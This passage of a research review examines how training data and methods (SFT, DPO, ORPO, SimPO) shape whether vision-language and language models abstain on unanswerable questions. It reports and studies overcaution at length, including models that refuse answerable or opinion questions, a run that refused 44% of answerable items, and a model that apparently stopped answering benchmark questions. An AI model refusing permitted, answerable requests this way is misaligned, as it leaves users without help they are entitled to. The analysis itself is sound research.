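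These comparisons don't include a copy of the model fine-tuned only on ordinary questions, but a supplementary experiment does, as one of four training mixtures. Models trained on more unsolvable questions got better at rejecting them and worse at ordinary questions, while training on more ordinary questions had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning in general is therefore unlikely to explain the improvement in rejecting unsolvable questions.

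Another test gives an estimate of how much this training lowers accuracy on ordinary questions. The researchers trained the 34B model on ordinary questions plus one type of unsolvable question. After training with wrong images, it rejected 95.8% of the wrong-image questions and had a dual accuracy of 73.6%. Its accuracy on the ordinary counterparts was therefore at most 77.8%, which is the 73.6% plus the 4.2% of pairs in which it failed to reject the wrong-image question. The untuned model reached 80.9% with a prompt designed for ordinary questions, so the training lowered accuracy by at least three points if the two prompts are comparable.

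In the same test, training on one kind of unanswerable question did not always help with other kinds. A copy trained on questions whose options didn't fit rejected 96.1% of such questions, but its dual accuracy on wrong images was 26.7%, half the untuned model's 53.4%. It also did worse than the untuned model when the correct option was missing (45.2% against 53.2%). Training on questions with the correct option missing transferred better. That copy rejected 96.4% of the questions whose options didn't fit, but its dual accuracy on wrong images was 51.7%, no better than before training.

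Training on one kind of unanswerable question did not help the model with the others, which suggests that a general reluctance to decline was not the whole problem. The model seems to have learned what to look for in each kind. Some of what it learned may not concern the image, since a probe could detect a missing option from the text alone.

### Altered photographs in UNK-VQA

Guo and colleagues made their 10,000 examples by altering questions and photographs from VQA v2, a widely used dataset. They replaced a noun in the question, added or removed a negation, swapped the photograph for a similar one, covered the relevant object with a mask, or painted over it with another part of the image. At least three annotators then judged whether each altered question still had an answer, and many did. The training data therefore includes answerable questions about damaged images, so a model can't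 learn to refuse whenever an image has a black patch.

Two versions of LLaVA-1.6 were fine-tuned on the 7,000 training examples, with a prompt that told the model to reply "Unanswerable" to questions it couldn't answer. The prompt avoids the main problem with JDocQA, provided the untuned models got it too.

| LLaVA-1.6 version | Test | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | Answerable or unanswerable? | 48.18% | 58.00% |
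| Vicuna-13B | Open-ended reply | 21.53% | 52.49% |
| Mistral-7B | Answerable or unanswerable? | 56.98% | 56.35% |
| Mistral-7B | Open-ended reply | 49.30% | 54.16% |

The version built on Vicuna-13B improved substantially, but the one built on Mistral-7B gained only about five points on open-ended replies and got slightly worse at judging whether a question was answerable. Guo and colleagues describe the improvement as substantial for both versions, which overstates the Mistral-7B result.

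The 31-point jump in Vicuna-13B's open-ended accuracy is also hard to interpret. This measure counts correct answers and correct refusals together, and the model's accuracy at telling answerable from unanswerable questions rose by only 10 points. Much of the jump may have come from learning to reply in the short form that the test used. The experiment did not include a copy fine-tuned only on answerable questions, which could have settled this.

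Guo and colleagues also did not test how the fine-tuning affected LLaVA's performance on ordinary questions. They did test three older models on VQA v2 after training them on UNK-VQA. Overall accuracy fell from 77.41% to 74.41% for BLIP, from 71.35% to 61.50% for LXMERT, and from 62.73% to 39.15% for UpDn. Excessive refusal may not explain all of these drops. UNK-VQA has no yes/no questions, and UpDn's accuracy on the yes/no questions in VQA v2 fell from 80.32% to 57.86%, so UpDn may have lost some of its ability to answer them.

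### A recent experiment with blank and wrong images

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) ran the most complete comparison in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, using Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They took 3,000 training questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, documents and video frames. They paired each question with its proper image, a blank image, a wrong image from the same domain, and a wrong image from another domain. The target was the ordinary answer for the proper image and a refusal for the other three. Because the question stayed the same, only the image indicated whether the model should answer.

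They then retrained the model on different subsets of these examples, keeping every other setting fixed. The test used 500 new questions, each with all four kinds of image. Below, an "unsupported answer" is a response that treats a blank or wrong image as if it showed what the question asks about.

| Training examples | Unsupported answers | False refusals | Accuracy with the proper image |
|---|---|---|---|
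| None (original model) | 44.7% | 1.6% | 49.0% |
| Proper images only | 96.4% | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Proper images, plus refusals without blank or wrong images | 77.3% | 0.4% | 56.8% |
| All four kinds of image | 6.1% | 22.2% | 51.8% |

The second row is the control that UNK-VQA lacked. Fine-tuning on answerable questions alone made unsupported answers more than twice as common. This is direct evidence that training data without refusals can cause the problem, at least in fine-tuning.

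Some of that increase probably comes from the length of the replies. The original model tends to write full sentences, and the scoring doesn't penalize a reply that describes what the wrong image really shows, which a one-word answer can't do. When Ahmed and colleagues instructed the original model to answer directly, its rate of unsupported answers rose from 44.7% to 89.9%, almost as high as after fine-tuning. The same instruction had little effect on a version trained with their full method, whose rate went from 13.9% to 15.6%.

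Comparing the second and fourth rows avoids most of this difficulty, since both models learned from the same short answers. Adding refusals for blank and wrong images cut unsupported answers from 96.4% to 6.1%, but it also made the model refuse 22.2% of the answerable questions. Accuracy fell by only 4.4 points, so the model probably would have got many of the refused questions wrong anyway.

### Whether the model only learned to say no

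The third row of the table is a test of whether practice at refusing is enough. Ahmed and colleagues kept the proper images but added 9,000 examples with questions no photograph could answer, such as when it was taken. These examples used the same refusal sentence as those with wrong images. The resulting model still gave unsupported answers to 77.3% of the questions with blank or wrong images, and two further training runs gave similar results.

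A general willingness to refuse therefore doesn't explain the improvement in the fourth row. But the 9,000 examples used only 36 question templates, which a model could learn to recognise without looking at the image. Training on a more varied set might have transferred better.

Refusal training also generalized poorly when it involved images. A copy of the model trained on proper and blank images declined every question about a blank image, but gave unsupported answers to 91.6% of the questions about wrong images. When training included all four kinds of image, wrong images from the same domain were still the hardest case, with 17.0% of responses unsupported. Chest X-rays, for example, look much alike, so the model has to check the details to spot a wrong one.

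The broader results suggest the effect isn't limited to one model. Ahmed and colleagues applied a two-stage version of the method to ten base models, with extra runs for three of them. An additional stage before the refusal training trained the connector between the image encoder and the language model to match questions with the right images. The rate of unsupported answers fell in all 15 runs, from a range of 45.0–88.2% to a range of 2.9–18.1%.

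The rate of false refusals was less predictable. Across four runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B that differed only in their random seed, it ranged from 3.5% to 25.0%. One run of InternVL3-8B refused 44.3% of the answerable questions, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%. A single pair of fine-tuned models, such as each pair in JDocQA, could give a misleading impression of how correct refusals trade off against false ones.

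### Why answerable data leaves the behaviour open

Ahmed and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect the problem. Training on answers penalises a model according to how unlikely it considered the correct one. Take the best possible model that uses the image and the best possible model that ignores it. The difference between their average penalties is

I(A; V | Q) = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V)

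Here A is the answer, V is the image and Q is the question. H measures how uncertain the answer is, so the difference is how much uncertainty the image removes once the question is known. If nearly every banana in the training data is yellow, the image removes little uncertainty about the answer to "What colour is the banana?", and a model loses little by guessing.

In the ten domains tested, at least one of five commercial models answered 46.1% of the questions correctly without the image. This suggests that guessing often works, although it doesn't measure the quantity in the formula.

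If the training data contains no blank or mismatched images, the model's responses to such images can't affect its penalty, so training neither rewards nor discourages an invented answer. What the model does with these images depends on how it generalizes from the examples it has seen. This doesn't prove that the model must invent an answer; the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

### Transfer to other kinds of missing evidence

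Blank and wrong images are crude examples of missing evidence. Someone who asks about a blurred label, for instance, has usually supplied the right picture. Ahmed and colleagues did not train their model on blurred images, but its refusal rate rose from 22.2% to 74.8% as they blurred the correct ones. The model may have detected the loss of detail, or it may have become more likely to refuse any unusual image.

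Their method also reduced unsupported answers on MMStar, a separate benchmark, from 38.0% to 5.2%, and accuracy barely changed. But there too, they created the unanswerable cases with blank and wrong images. On HallusionBench, which tests whether models rely on the image, the training made no clear difference.

*From Knowing to Abstaining* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL models on 1,226 questions from VAD-R, whose unedited photographs lack the necessary evidence. Its method, Rep2Act, trains the model to write whether it will answer or abstain before it gives an explanation and a reply. The 3B model's accuracy at choosing between answering and abstaining rose from 56.67% to 86.33% on VAD-R. Simpler fine-tuning with the same kind of decision reached 76.67%, so about two-thirds of the gain didn't need Rep2Act's additional training objectives.

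The gains were far smaller on other benchmarks. The same measure rose from 53.27% to 56.84% on TUBench and from 50.64% to 55.38% on UNK-VQA. A model can therefore improve by 30 points on one kind of unanswerable question and by only 4 or 5 on others. Accuracy on three ordinary benchmarks fell by less than 0.4 points for the 3B model and by less than 0.7 for the 7B model. The study compares Rep2Act with untuned models and other methods, but not with a copy trained only on answerable questions, so unlike the study by Ahmed and colleagues, it can't isolate the effect of the unanswerable examples.

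## How the share and kind of negative samples change refusal

About 15% of JDocQA's questions are unanswerable, while Ahmed and colleagues trained their main model on three refusal examples for every answered one. A simple calculation shows why the share of negative samples should affect refusal, and several experiments have varied that share.

### An idealised model of the share

Suppose a share p of the training items is unanswerable, and the model detects some sign of trouble in an item, such as a smudge on a chart label. The strength of this evidence is how many times likelier the sign is on an unanswerable item than on an answerable one. If the model learns to match the frequencies in its training data, Bayes' rule gives

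odds of abstaining = strength of the evidence × p / (1 − p)

If 20 of 1,000 training items (2%) are unanswerable, and a smudge appears on all 20 and on 5% of the other 980, the model sees 69 smudged items. Abstaining is right for only 20 of them, or 29%. The model still answers most smudged items, even though a smudge is 20 times as likely on an unanswerable item as on an answerable one.

| Unanswerable share of training items | Probability of abstaining, evidence 20 times likelier | Probability of abstaining, evidence twice as likely |
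|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2% | 29% | 4% |
| 15% | 78% | 26% |
| 50% | 95% | 67% |

If the training set has no unanswerable items, even the strongest evidence that a question is unanswerable does not make the model abstain. With a 50% share, shown in the last column, the model abstains on two-thirds of slightly blurred items, even though a slight blur is only weak evidence. If only 5% of users' questions are unanswerable, about nine in ten of those refusals will be on answerable questions.

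This idealisation ignores any tendency to decline that the model already had from earlier training. It also treats the strength of the evidence as fixed, although training may teach a model to detect more. It suits SFT, where the model imitates its data, better than preference training. A model that always gives its most likely response will switch abruptly from answering to abstaining once the odds that the question is unanswerable pass 1. At a 2% share of negative samples, that takes evidence more than 49 times as likely to appear with an unanswerable question as with an answerable one. The threshold falls to about 6 times at a 15% share, and at 50% any evidence that favours "unanswerable" is enough.

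### Ratios of positive to negative examples in LRV-Instruction

*Mitigating Hallucination in Large Multi-Modal Models via Robust Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports an early experiment on the share of negative samples. VLMs at the time tended to answer yes to almost anything, and most had been fine-tuned only on positive instructions.

Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write LRV-Instruction, a dataset of 400,000 instructions covering 16 kinds of task. For most images, GPT-4 received only detailed captions and object positions. Each negative instruction mentions an object or activity that isn't in the image, gives a real object a false attribute (such as the wrong clothes for a woman in the image), or alters a fact such as a name or date. The right response is usually to say "no" or correct the premise, not to abstain.

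Fine-tuning on this data raised the accuracy of mPLUG-Owl, a small open VLM, from 0.55 to 0.78 on the negative items of MME, a yes/no benchmark. Accuracy on the positive items also rose, from 0.62 to 0.69. But the new data replaced part of mPLUG-Owl's original mixture and covered many more tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the negative samples alone. Liu and colleagues attribute the gain on positive items to the variety of tasks.

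Their test of different ratios is more informative. They told the model to reply only "yes" or "no" and measured its accuracy on their own evaluation set.

| Positive to negative training examples | Accuracy on positive items | Accuracy on negative items |
|---|---|---|
| All positive | 0.97 | 0.05 |
| 2:1 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| 1:1 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| 1:2 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| All negative | 0.10 | 0.98 |

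The copy of the model trained only on positive examples answered "yes" to nearly everything, while the copy trained only on negative examples nearly always answered "no". Switching from all positive examples to a 1:1 mix raised the score on negative items by 80 points and lowered it on positive items by 5. A blanket shift toward "no" would have lowered the score on positive items far more, so the model trained on the mix learned more than a bias.

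The idealised formula doesn't fit these numbers well. In the formula, moving from 2:1 to 1:1 doubles the odds of a "no", which can raise the average probability of that answer by at most 17 points, however strong or weak the evidence. Accuracy on negative items rose by 35 points. The model may have always given its most likely answer, so that a modest change in the odds flipped many replies at once. The extra negatives may also have taught it to check the image more carefully. With only one result per ratio, chance could explain part of the rise.

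Liu and colleagues recommend a balanced mixture, which is reasonable if both kinds of question matter equally. Compared with the 2:1 mixture, the 1:1 mixture scores 3 points lower on positive questions and 35 points higher on negative ones, so its overall score is higher whenever more than about 8% of questions are negative.

They also take the result as confirmation that models hallucinate because they lack negative instructions. The result shows that this lack is enough to produce a model that answers yes to everything, but not whether it explains the failures of models trained in other ways. The experiment also tested no share between 0% and 33%, a range that includes JDocQA's 15%.

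The kind of negative also mattered. GPT-4 graded the accuracy of responses from 0 to 10. Fine-tuning raised mPLUG-Owl's score from 4.20 to 8.90 on instructions that mention absent things, from 2.46 to 6.50 on false attributes, and from 2.57 to 6.25 on altered facts. Liu and colleagues think false attributes are harder because they depend on fine visual detail, and call for stronger vision encoders.

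Results on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether a given object is in the picture, support the same conclusion. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 52% to 86% when the absent objects were chosen at random, but only from 60% to 65% when they were objects that often appear alongside what the picture shows. Negative examples can make a model more likely to answer "no", but they help less when the model can't determine from the image whether "no" is correct.

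### Paired examples in MMVU-Train

A model might learn to distinguish the two cases better if each negative example is paired with a positive one about the same image. *Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* (2025) tested this while developing MMVU-Train, a dataset of 112,000 examples. The researchers had noticed that many models understood an image but still answered misleading questions about it wrongly, and they suspected that a shortage of negative samples was the cause.

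GPT-4V wrote the pairs in two formats. The first used short answers. For example, a kitchen photograph might come with "Is there a bowl of food on the counter?" (yes) and "Is there a vase of flowers on the counter?" (no). In the second, each question had four options that mixed right and wrong answers with right and wrong reasons. The test had 300 pairs of four-option questions, with one ordinary question and one misleading question in each pair.

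The table shows how often models trained on each set got the ordinary question right and how often they got both questions in a pair right. The first figure is derived from the study's two published measures.

| Training data | Ordinary question right | Both questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Short replies, positive only | 77.7% | 30.3% |
| Short replies, negative only | not recoverable | 0.0% |
| Short replies, pairs | 75.3% | 27.7% |
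| Four options, positive only | 75.3% | 27.3% |
| Four options, negative only | 59.3% | 26.0% |
| Four options, pairs | 73.3% | 43.3% |

Adding negative examples to the positives raised the score by 16 points in the four-option format but gained nothing in the short-reply format. One likely reason for the difference is that the test also used four options. The format alone can't explain the gain, though, since positive examples in the four-option format did no better than short replies. The paired set presumably also contained more questions than either half, which may account for some of the difference.

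An earlier trial showed that even how negatives are added to the training data can matter. Appending negative questions to 24,000 existing training conversations lowered the share of pairs in which the model answered both questions correctly from 27.3% to 21.3%. Mixing the negatives into the training set instead raised it to 31.3%.

They then varied the amount of paired data in a mixture of 106,000 examples. Without any, the model got 44.0% of the pairs right.

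| Amount of MMVU-Train | Replacing other data | Added to the mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 45.3% | 50.0% |
| 24,000 | 47.0% | 48.7% |
| 48,000 | 47.3% | 47.0% |

*Unveiling the Ignorance of MLLMs* concludes that replacing data works better than adding it, but adding did better at two of the three sizes on the study's own misleading questions. With only 300 pairs, each score has a sampling error of about 3 points, so the table isn't enough to show which is better, or whether more negative data helps beyond the first 12,000 examples.

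A larger trial gave more consistent results. The researchers trained three models on a set of 649,000 examples that included all 112,000 negative ones (about 17% of the set). The share of pairs in which the models answered both questions correctly rose by 1.7 to 3.7 points, and accuracy on the ordinary questions fell by 2 points or less.

None of this measures abstention, because every misleading question has an answer. For the short-reply format, GPT-4V was instructed not to write questions whose answer is "uncertain". In the four-option format, two published examples include "It's unclear" as an option, both times as a wrong answer. A model trained on many such examples could become better at resisting misleading questions but less likely to abstain when a question can't be answered. Some of the labels are also wrong. For a question about whether there are three people in the kitchen, the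 answer labeled correct is that there is only one, but the photograph shows two.

### Small shares of unanswerable maths problems

Text-only research has tested smaller shares of negative samples, with an actual refusal as the target response. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) studied a method that rewards a model for answers that an automatic check finds correct. They used about 40,000 competition maths problems and replaced 0%, 1%, 10%, 30% or 50% of them with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini.

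In one original problem, someone writes consecutive whole numbers starting with 1 on a blackboard and erases one of them. The average of the rest is 35 7/17, and the task is to find the erased number. The unanswerable version leaves out "starting with 1", so many answers are possible. After ordinary training, a model assumed there were 18 numbers and gave an answer.

Every prompt told the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer, so a lack of permission to decline can't explain the failures. The reward is a better explanation. The model earned 1 point for correctly answering an answerable problem or for replying "I don't know" to an unanswerable one, and nothing otherwise. If every training problem is answerable, "I don't know" never earns a point but a guess sometimes does, so the training unintentionally discourages refusal.

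The same reasoning shows when refusing starts to pay. Let q be the probability that a problem is unanswerable, given what the model can detect, and c its chance of answering correctly if the problem is answerable. Refusing earns q on average and answering earns (1 − q) × c, so refusing pays when

q / (1 − q) > c

Combining this with the earlier formula shows how strong the evidence must be for refusing to be the better choice. For a model that solves half of the answerable problems, the evidence must be about 50 times more likely on an unanswerable problem than on an answerable one when 1% of samples are negative, and 4.5 times more likely when 10% are. At 50%, refusing is better even when the evidence slightly favors the problem being answerable.

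The results follow this pattern fairly well. Ordinary training lowered the refusal rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on unanswerable maths word problems from 30% to 8%. Making 1% of the training problems unanswerable had little effect on any of the four models, but making 10% unanswerable changed three of them substantially. The table compares training with no unanswerable problems and training with 10%.

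| Model | Unanswerable word problems refused | Unanswerable factual questions refused | Answerable competition problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 55% → 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 57% → 50% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 15% → 12% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 57% → 47% |

The smallest model needed a 30% share of negative samples, at which its average refusal rate jumped from about 15% to 90%. It may have been worse at spotting what was missing. It's also possible that reinforcement can only strengthen replies a model already produces occasionally, and that a larger share gave its rare refusals more chances to earn a reward.

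Shi and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as minimal, which is fair for four of the five sets of answerable problems, where no model lost more than 5 points at the 10% share. The larger drops in the last column come from a set of only 40 problems. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B lost 10 points there but hardly learned to refuse, so false refusals are probably not the only cause. The loss was clearer at a 50% share, where average accuracy on answerable problems fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama.

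Scores on factual questions jumped even though the training contained only maths, and Shi and colleagues infer that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge. But all of the factual questions were unanswerable (such as "Where are all aliens located?"), and all of the answerable test questions were about maths or related subjects. A model that had learned to refuse anything that wasn't a maths problem would get the same near-perfect score. Adding a few hundred answerable factual questions would have tested this.

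In a sample of the training data that two of the researchers checked by hand, about 13% of o3-mini's problems were not properly unanswerable, so the reward sometimes taught the models to refuse problems they could have solved.

### Which examples carry the refusals

Two datasets with the same share of refusals can still have quite different effects. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tried to trace abstention in four open language models to individual fine-tuning examples. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The score of an example z is

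influence(z) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ is the model's weights, and f measures how likely the model is to abstain on 300 questions where it should. L is the training penalty on the example. ∇ gives the direction in weight space in which a quantity increases fastest, and H describes how the total penalty curves around the current weights. A positive score means that giving the example more weight should make abstention more likely.

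One high-scoring example pairs a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland with a refusal on the grounds that Alice is fictional. In a low-scoring example, the question is whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know", and the response is a confident comparison.

Luo and colleagues took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores ("helpful") and the 1,600 with the lowest ("harmful") from 64,000 training examples, so each group was 2.5% of the data. They retrained the models after deleting one group, doubling its weight, or replacing its responses with refusals. As a control, they did the same with random examples.

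Deleting examples or doubling their weight had small, erratic effects, sometimes opposite to those predicted. Removing the 1,600 examples scored as contributing most to abstention did not reliably reduce it. The scores may be poor predictors of the effects of full retraining, or the remaining examples may have taught the model the same thing. Either way, the study gives little support to the idea that a model's abstention depends on a few identifiable examples.

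Rewriting the responses worked much better. The table gives abstention recall, with precision in brackets.

| Model | Original data | Random examples rewritten | Helpful examples rewritten | Harmful examples rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-1B | 35.4% (66.3%) | 38.5% (66.3%) | 43.0% (63.1%) | 49.0% (61.7%) |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 47.5% (74.6%) | 47.6% (67.2%) | 56.1% (69.4%) | 63.2% (63.8%) |
| Gemma3-4B | 42.0% (72.5%) | 47.5% (72.3%) | 62.8% (66.0%) | 49.3% (71.7%) |
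| OLMo2-7B | 46.9% (77.0%) | 50.2% (72.7%) | 59.7% (70.7%) | 63.3% (67.7%) |

Rewriting random examples as refusals raised recall by less than 6 points, while rewriting the same number of selected examples raised it by 7 to 21. This fits the idealised model, in which attaching a refusal to a random question raises the share of refusals without teaching the vision-language model what an unanswerable question looks like. Many of the selected questions did resemble unanswerable ones. Replacing their responses with eager compliance instead of refusals lowered recall. Increasing the share of rewritten data from 1.25% to 2.5% and then 5% generally had a larger effect.

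Rewriting the selected examples led to more correct abstentions but also more false refusals. Luo and colleagues call the increase in false refusals minor, yet it nearly cancelled out the additional correct abstentions, so the share of all questions on which the models correctly chose whether to abstain changed by less than 1.5 points. The change could still be worthwhile for someone who minds an invented answer much more than an unnecessary refusal.

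The effect was also narrow. Recall rose most on questions with no known answer or with a false premise, which made up most of the 300 questions used to compute the influence scores. On questions that leave out necessary context, rewriting the selected examples did not reliably beat rewriting random ones and often did worse.

### How far the text results apply to images

The argument about rewards should also apply to VLMs. If a model earns points only for correct answers, refusing never earns any, whether the problem comes as text or as a photograph. The arithmetic for the share of negative samples is also the same for both.

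The percentages are much less likely to carry over to VLMs, because they depend on how strong the evidence is that something is missing. A language model receives every word of a maths problem, so it can in principle work out that a condition is missing. When a chart has been shrunk, a VLM's encoder may pass on very little that distinguishes a label that is hard to read from one that isn't there. The 10% share that restored refusal in maths could be too small for such charts, but raising it to 50% might produce refusals mainly by teaching the model to refuse whenever an image is slightly blurred.

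The narrow gains in Luo and colleagues' study are another reason for caution. Targeted rewriting didn't reliably help with questions that leave out necessary context, which are probably the closest text equivalent of a cropped form or a covered table cell.

Even with images, the share of refusals in the training data can be a poor predictor of how well the training works. Ahmed and colleagues used two training sets, each made up of 75% refusals. Refusals for blank or wrong images worked far better than refusals for questions that no photograph could answer.

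## Fine-tuning and preference training compared, and the cost in false refusals

Training a model on the same refusals can give quite different results with SFT than with preference methods, because what the model learns from an example depends on the method. It is harder to find out how many false refusals each method causes, since some of the studies that compare methods never tested the trained models on ordinary answerable questions.

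### How each method uses an example of abstention

For the chart with the blurred budget label, a preference pair consists of the question, a preferred response ("The label is too blurred to read") and a worse one ("Customer Support").

SFT trains the model only on the preferred response, which here is the refusal. It makes each token of the refusal more likely after the tokens before it. The guess becomes less likely only because probabilities have to add up to 1.

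DPO uses both responses, along with a frozen copy of the model from before the training. In the form given by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Drawing the Line*, the penalty for one pair is

−log σ(β × [log(π(r) / π₀(r)) − log(π(g) / π₀(g))])

Here r is the refusal, g is the guess, and π and π₀ are the probabilities that the model being trained and the frozen copy, respectively, give to a response. σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the comparison counts. The penalty shrinks as training makes the refusal more likely relative to the guess, measured against the frozen copy.

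Suppose the model initially gives the refusal a probability of 1% and the guess 40%. The term in square brackets becomes 2.3 if training either raises the refusal to 10% or cuts the guess to 4%, with the other probability unchanged. DPO rewards both changes equally, but after the second the model is only less likely to say "Customer Support" and may well invent another budget category.

ORPO does without the frozen copy. It adds a comparison to the ordinary SFT penalty:

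SFT penalty − λ × log σ(log(odds(r) / odds(g)))

The odds of a response are its probability divided by one minus its probability, and λ sets the weight of the comparison. ORPO's first term always pushes up the probability of the refusal itself.

SimPO has no frozen copy and no SFT term. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two responses, and the refusal has to win by a margin, γ:

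−log σ(β × [average(r) − average(g)] − γ)

Averaging matters because refusals tend to be long, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole response. Without averaging, a two-word guess would have an advantage. SimPO's loss, like DPO's, depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores.

SFT and ORPO should therefore be the more dependable ways to make a model refuse.

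### The same three models under four methods

Suresh and colleagues found this when they trained three open models on 10,000 examples and tested them on 900 unanswerable MoHoBench questions about 176 images that were not in the training data. The table shows how often each model refused when given only the image and the question. The figures in brackets are the share of mixed responses, which contain refusal language but also attempt an answer.

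| Training | InternVL3-2B | InternVL3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% (1.8%) | 26.6% (1.6%) | 34.7% (2.4%) |
| SFT | 87.7% (27.9%) | 90.3% (17.1%) | 94.9% (17.7%) |
| ORPO | 83.9% (33.2%) | 87.3% (13.4%) | 94.2% (22.3%) |
| DPO | 40.4% (2.1%) | 31.1% (1.0%) | 88.7% (24.1%) |
| SimPO | 20.0% (2.8%) | 27.7% (1.7%) | 38.9% (2.6%) |

SFT and ORPO raised every model above 80%. DPO did nearly as well on Qwen2.5-VL-7B but added less than 5 points on InternVL3-8B, and SimPO made little difference for any model.

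The models' stated reasons for refusing changed too. Before training, they gave no clear reason in 29% to 38% of their refusals. After SFT, they cited a lack of visual evidence in nearly all of them. The models may only have copied this reason from the refusals they were trained on, so the change isn't clear evidence of better judgment.

Some of the increase in refusals has little to do with missing evidence. About a third of the test questions (305) ask for opinions or philosophical judgments, and the untrained models refused at most 6.2% of these. To reach their totals, the SFT models must have refused at least 64% to 85% of the opinion questions, even if they refused all the others. Users who want an opinion, such as whether a painting is gloomy, might consider these refusals a loss.

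### Responses that refuse and answer

Mixed responses that commit to an answer are supposed to count as attempted answers, but the AI model that classified the responses evidently didn't always apply this rule. When the prompt also told the SFT version of InternVL3-2B to refuse if the evidence was insufficient, the classifier labeled only 3 responses as attempted answers but 277 as mixed, so at least 274 mixed responses must have counted as refusals.

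The same arithmetic gives limits for the figures in the table. InternVL3-2B trained with ORPO produced 755 refusals, 145 attempted answers and 299 mixed responses. Between 154 and 299 of the mixed responses were therefore counted as refusals. So the model refused without also attempting an answer on between 51% and 67% of the questions, compared with its reported refusal rate of 83.9%. This is still several times the untrained rate, and Suresh and colleagues found that every main effect remained when they excluded mixed responses.

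How bad a mixed response is depends on what it adds to the refusal. "I can't read the label, but the other categories are all departments" is useful, whereas "I can't read the label, but it's Customer Support" still answers the unanswerable question. The study counts mixed responses but doesn't separate these two kinds.

MoHoBench (Zhu et al.) includes a borderline example from its training experiments. When asked about the purpose of "the item on the table", a model trained with DPO said it couldn't tell, then added that the item could be a phone or a lamp. The instructions for writing the target refusals allowed background information after the refusal, so a model trained on such targets might learn to continue after refusing.

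### What the checks for false refusals could detect

Suresh and colleagues asked each of the 12 trained model versions to explain what was in each of the 176 test images, and none ever refused. They also compared accuracy on 650 MMMU questions before and after training. The changes ranged from a loss of 2.15 points to a gain of 0.92, all small enough to be due to chance.

The first check rules out little beyond a model that refuses everything, because "Explain what is in the image" is nothing like a MoHoBench question. A model could learn to describe images on request but refuse any specific question about a photograph, and still get a perfect score.

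MMMU is a harder test, but it also differs in form because most of its questions come with answer options. Accuracy scores can hide refusals, as they did in the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues. These models got roughly half of the MMMU questions wrong before training, and refusing a question they would have got wrong does not lower their accuracy.

A better check would pair each unanswerable question with an answerable one about the same image. For example, "Which event are these dressed-up dogs attending?" could be paired with "What are the dogs wearing?" Suresh and colleagues acknowledge that they had no such pairs. The results could be reported as in *From Knowing to Abstaining*, which gives recall on answerable questions beside abstention recall. Without recall on answerable questions, nobody knows how many false refusals came with the jump from 13.9% to 87.7%.

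The paper doesn't report whether the 10,000 training examples included answerable questions, but a subset used in a separate experiment suggests they didn't. Of the 5,000 examples in that subset, 4,958 belong to MoHoBench's four unanswerable categories. A random half of a mixed training set would contain many more answerable questions.

However, the subset may not have been random. Zhu and colleagues had trained models with the same four methods on 5,000 refusal pairs and 5,000 pairs from RLHF-V, a dataset of human corrections to model responses. If Suresh and colleagues reused that mixture, their 5,000 examples could be its refusal half. The published details are consistent with either a random subset or the refusal half.

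### MoHoBench's own training runs

Zhu and colleagues added the RLHF-V pairs to prevent excessive refusal. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two sizes of InternVL2.5, then tested the models on 1,320 new unanswerable questions. All four methods worked in their experiments, including the two that did poorly for Suresh and colleagues.

| Model | Refusals before training | Refusals after training | MMMU before | MMMU after |
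|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, SimPO | 28.9% | 99.6% | 50.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, ORPO | 28.9% | 97.5% | 50.9% | 47.8% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, SFT | 13.1% | 95.7% | 53.2% | 51.4% |
| InternVL2.5-8B, DPO | 13.1% | 96.9% | 53.2% | 52.6% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, SFT | 14.3% | 98.7% | 42.3% | 41.4% |
| InternVL2.5-2B, SimPO | 14.3% | 83.0% | 42.3% | 42.3% |

SimPO took Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 99.6% here but only to 38.9% in the later study. Both studies used the same base model and the same kind of questions, so the gap probably comes from the training data or settings. Recorded memory use also suggests that the later study's runs differed in more than the method. Its DPO runs used only 30% to 55% as much memory as SFT, although DPO normally needs at least as much because it also runs a frozen copy of the model. Neither study shows that DPO or SimPO is inherently weak at teaching refusal.

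The published scores for reasons and helpfulness may have been swapped for some methods. On a ten-point scale for the reasons given, refusals from the SFT models averaged between 3.1 and 3.6, close to the range reserved for refusals with no explanation. But the sample SFT refusals include long explanations. One corrects a question about pepperoni and mushrooms by listing the toppings actually on the pizza. The same models scored about 7 for helpfulness, which is high for models that refuse nearly everything.

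To test transfer, Zhu and colleagues trained models only on questions about ordinary photographs, then tested them on HaloQuest, an image set that includes synthetic pictures. Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained with DPO refused 99.91% of the unanswerable questions there, but its MMMU accuracy fell from 50.85% to 17.03%, below what random guessing would score on questions with four options. The model had probably stopped giving usable answers to many MMMU questions, perhaps by refusing.

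With SimPO in the same setting, the model refused 98.49% of the unanswerable questions and its MMMU accuracy didn't fall. The DPO version would score slightly higher on a benchmark with only unanswerable questions.

### Refusing what the model does not know

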